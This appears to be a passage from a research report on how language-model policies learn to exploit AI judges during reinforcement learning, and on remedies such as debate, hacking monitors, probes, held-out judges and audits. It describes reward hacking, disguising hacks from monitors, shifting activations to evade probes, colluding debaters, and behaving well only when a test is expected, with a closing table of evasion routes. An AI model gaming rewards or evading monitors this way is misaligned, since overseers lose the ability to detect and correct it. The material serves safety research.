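Whatever the reason some models exploit judges better than others, developers need to know how much it matters. The argument for concern has four steps:

1. Judges make systematic mistakes.
2. A capable policy can anticipate some of those mistakes.
3. Training rewards a policy for using that information.
4. Policies with better implicit judge models will therefore hack more, and their high scores will stop being evidence of good behaviour.

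The first step is the best supported. Even the most robust judge in Wang's experiment, the 7B Qwen model, accepted about half of all wrong answers late in training. In every setup that Kenton and colleagues tried, a single policy trained on a judge's scores learned to hack the judge. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Still, a judge can make too few mistakes for a given policy to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a half-billion-parameter judge called xVerify accepted each of the 14 fake answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

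There is less evidence for the second step. Small models can forecast scores to some extent, but they seem to do it mostly by recognizing good answers or expecting typical scores. The clearest case of a policy anticipating an evaluator's specific mistakes is Beigi and colleagues' coding model, but its evaluator was a test program with fixed rules rather than an AI judge.

The third step is ambiguous, because GRPO can strengthen either the use of information about the judge or a habit that produces the same text. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect more use of information about the judge as training grows. Tracking what the grader rewards works in many environments, while most habits work in only a few.

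*Reward is not the optimization target* makes the main objection, which is that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing trash and putting it away, but the agent need not want the reward. This is a good objection to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition.

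It offers judges little protection, though. The Columbia policies exploited their judges through habits that the researchers had planted, without needing any such goal. A policy can also act on beliefs about its judge for some other purpose, such as avoiding retraining. And language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so reasoning about a grader is one of the routines that reward can strengthen.

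The fourth step makes two claims, and the first doesn't follow from the other steps. When Beigi and colleagues gave their model a sound evaluator, the model kept most of its knowledge of the loopholes but almost stopped using them. If a judge mostly rewards good work, a policy that anticipates the judge will often do good work. Modelling the judge better leads to more hacking only where the judge's preferences conflict with quality and the policy is inclined to follow the judge.

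The claim about high scores is harder to rebut. Suppose that 95% of well-intentioned models pass an honesty test, and so do 40% of models with dishonest habits. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is well-intentioned by 95/40, or about 2.4. But reward-seekers that know what the test rewards might also pass 95% of the time, and then a pass wouldn't help distinguish them from well-intentioned models.

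Højmark and colleagues argue that the same problem affects training. A reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its judge gets full reward, so training gives it no incentive to change its strategy. If it misbehaves and loses reward, it may only learn what this particular judge rewards. The usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong objective is more varied training tasks, but that works only if some of them reward the intended objective and the learned one differently. This is a prediction about future models, though it fits well with the late o3 checkpoint, which kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the judge rewarded.

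### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem theoretically in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, before most of the experiments were done. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the AI must have information about the tampering. The problem is how to train it to report that information.

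An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the AI's internal information. Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then rely on it for harder ones. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the AI's own information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and reports that.

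| Scene | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | It is safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief takes it after secretly altering the camera feed | It is safe | "Gone" | "Safe" |

The two reports agree when the overseer's beliefs are true. If every training scene resembles the first two rows, both reporters have the same training loss, so nothing in the data favours the honest one.

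Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If overseers label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 980 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. In this report's terms, the human simulator has an accurate implicit judge model and uses it to answer.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a formal result that also covers AI evaluators. They call the dishonest reporter an evaluation simulator and prove two theorems about it. The first is that every agent that responds optimally to any change in its environment will be an evaluation simulator if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn.

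The second theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and gets every training example right, but would miss some subtler bugs elsewhere. A model could learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training strategy doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents, it may produce a model that predicts what the engineer would say.

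"May" matters here because the theorem gives no probability. Christiano and colleagues themselves found it plausible that a reporter would generalize honestly, because the AI has already worked out what is happening and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, with enough capability and information, an agent is honest exactly when its answers are true, so correct feedback does reward honesty. Better judges are therefore worth having, but good behaviour under them can't guarantee that a model is honest.

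### Using a judge model to meet real standards

If models can work out what an evaluator rewards, developers could try describing a better evaluator to them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this by labelling each training example with a description of the flawed feedback behind it. After training, the model was given a label for an ideal evaluator that it had never encountered.

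In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. Without labels for how suggestible each evaluator is, a policy can't predict when agreeing will earn more, but with accurate labels it can learn to agree with suggestible evaluators and correct strict ones.

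The trained model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers with a label describing a completely strict evaluator, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. The improvement depended heavily on chance, because three of the nine runs did not learn to use the labels.

In the other experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on articles that all leaned progressive or conservative. Accurately labelling the articles' slant during training, then giving the model the label "UNBIASED" when it was used, raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model, before training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels reversed less than half of the drop.

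These small experiments suggest that anticipating a judge can help a model meet legitimate standards. But the method works by making the model's behaviour depend on a description of the evaluator. It would fail if the model didn't believe the description, and anyone able to change the description could bring the flattery back.

### Debate training

Debate keeps the weak judge but gives it criticism from a stronger model. Kenton and colleagues trained their Gemini policy to solve maths problems as Alice and to critique those solutions as Bob. Each role can reason privately before writing. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

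The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, r, and Bob's is 1 − r, so six favourable votes give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both roles use the same weights, and each training step updates the model on both but leaves the judge unchanged. After training, developers discard the critiques and use only Alice's first answer.

In ordinary training, a wrong answer that fools the judge earns full reward. In a debate, a critic gains by exposing the wrong answer, and it can adapt its critiques as the answering model finds new tricks. This adaptation seems to matter, since preliminary debates with a fixed critic worked no better than ordinary training.

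Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining as it did with the judge alone. This is the more useful result because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop a run whose accuracy declines.

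In ordinary training, the judge's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became superficial, whereas in debates it kept working through the solution step by step. Alice stopped impersonating the judge but still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

With the weakened judge, a single critique helped less, but adding a rebuttal from Alice brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and Alice replied in bold type and capitals.

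Debate also gives the policy a second chance to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, Bob, the critic, wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem, which made accuracy collapse. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to hacking by the critic by default unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

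This matters if the policy acts on beliefs about its judge. Because Alice and Bob share weights, any information about the judge's weaknesses is available to both. Bob can use it to expose an exploit or to carry one out. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training on the reward led it to attack them anyway. Discarding the critiques after training doesn't undo the changes that learning to write them made to the shared weights.

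The method also assumes that both players want to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so Kenton and colleagues propose starting debate training before a model is likely to do this. Their evidence so far comes from competition maths, where an answer is either right or wrong. In a debate about a value judgment or an open-ended research question, the judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

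### Monitors that penalize hacking

A monitor checks for hacking while leaving the original reward in place. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared several ways to use one. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where a solution could replace the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten runs. The monitors were either a language model, Qwen3 235B, that read the answers or a probe that read the internal activity of the model being trained.

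When flagged answers simply lost points, most runs still ended in hacking. The policy learned to make its hacks look innocent to the language-model monitor. The share of hacks followed by an explanation rose from 5% without the monitor to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

When the probe's scores were used as a penalty, the policy first found hacks that the probe had always missed. Later, the policy's internal activity shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text. The policy never had direct access to the probe, so penalties alone were enough to cause this.

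Monitors that made random mistakes did much better. Wong and colleagues simulated them by flipping a fixed share of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat the real ones, even where the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes give the policy no pattern to learn, unlike systematic ones. Friedl and colleagues' first theorem depends on the same distinction.

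The rewards show why this matters. A program that passed the tests earned 3 points, with another 0.5 for code that ran, and a flagged answer lost 3. When hacking typically began, the policy could solve about 35% of problems honestly. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more reward. But if the policy learns to disguise its hacks so that the monitor catches only 60% of them, hacking earns 3.5 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.7 on average and becomes the better strategy. False alarms also favour hacking, because they lower the average reward for honest attempts.

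Easier problems raise that return. On the easiest set, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest. This fits the Columbia finding that policies exploited their judges only on hard problems.

Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but created more pressure to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setup, with a double penalty that grew with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs degenerated until the policy wrote only wrong answers that satisfied the probe. Screening instead drops flagged answers from the update. This stopped the policy from shifting its internal activity away from the probe, but hacks that the probe missed still earned reward and spread. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a language model.

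Training a probe on hacks from earlier runs prevented hacking, but when the order of the training data changed, the policy's internal activity still drifted away from what the probe detects. A policy can therefore learn to evade its monitor even in a run without visible hacking.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, using a more capable monitor, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. In a medical chat task that partly rewarded agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses, these changes cut that agreement by 23 percentage points without making the answers worse. In a task that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, they eliminated nearly all the reward hacking by making up facts, while a probe reduced fabrication by only 9 points.

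The researchers used one small model that did not reason in writing, and each of the three tasks had a loophole they already understood. Given information that a monitor was present, a policy could disguise its first hack instead of learning to disguise hacks through many penalties.

### Stronger judges, held-out judges and audits

Replacing the judge with a stronger one is simpler than adding a critic or a monitor. Within each model family that Wang tested, the larger judge was swayed less. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested four language models as monitors. All four performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. The policy solved 19.4% of test problems honestly after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Letting the monitor reason first helped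 Qwen but made GLM worse, apparently because GLM became more likely to accept comments that justified the hack.

Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to which judge is harder to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a fine-tuned judge was more accurate than its original model (0.979 against 0.933), but policies exploited it more often. Developers who correct a judge's known flaws instead of replacing it risk reward bias substitution.

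A held-out judge, which scores the policy but never trains it, can reveal exploitation that the training judge misses, but only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. When Qwen3 235B's accuracy as a monitor fell by 43% during training, three monitors from other developers, none of them used in the training, lost 30% to 34% on the same answers. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy also fooled GPT-4.1 without training on its scores. If developers repeatedly choose whichever version of a policy the held-out judge scores highest, they begin to optimize against that judge too.

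Auditing a policy before training requires far fewer samples than training it. The Columbia team measured a policy's propensities with about 4,000 sampled answers, roughly 5% of the number generated in one of the team's training runs. Developers can use such an exposure audit to decide which known flaw to fix first. The audit can't cover tricks that nobody has listed, and it doesn't reliably predict which trick will dominate later.

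The table shows what each remedy can do about ordinary reinforcement of tricks and what it leaves unsolved if the policy acts on beliefs about its judge.

| Remedy | What it can stop or reveal | What a policy acting on beliefs could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Debate training | Tricks that a critic can expose briefly | Use the same beliefs, as critic, to mislead the judge |
| Penalties from a monitor | Hacks that the monitor recognizes | Disguise hacks to suit the monitor |
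| Screening by a monitor | Reinforcement of recognized hacks | Choose hacks that the monitor misses |
| Stronger judge | Mistakes that only weaker judges make | Look for the mistakes that remain |
| Held-out judge | Exploits specific to the training judge | Behave well whenever it expects a test |
| Exposure audit | Known tricks that the policy already writes | Start using a trick after learning about the judge |
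| Evaluation-conditioned training | Biases that developers can describe | Ignore a description it does not believe |

The grader gap directly tests whether good behaviour depends on a belief about the judge, which none of these remedies does. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training instead of waiting for the finished model. Such audits would detect the problem but not remove it. Developers would also have to be careful about training models to reduce the gap, because when Wong and colleagues used a probe to penalize policies, the policies learned to lower the probe's score while they continued hacking.
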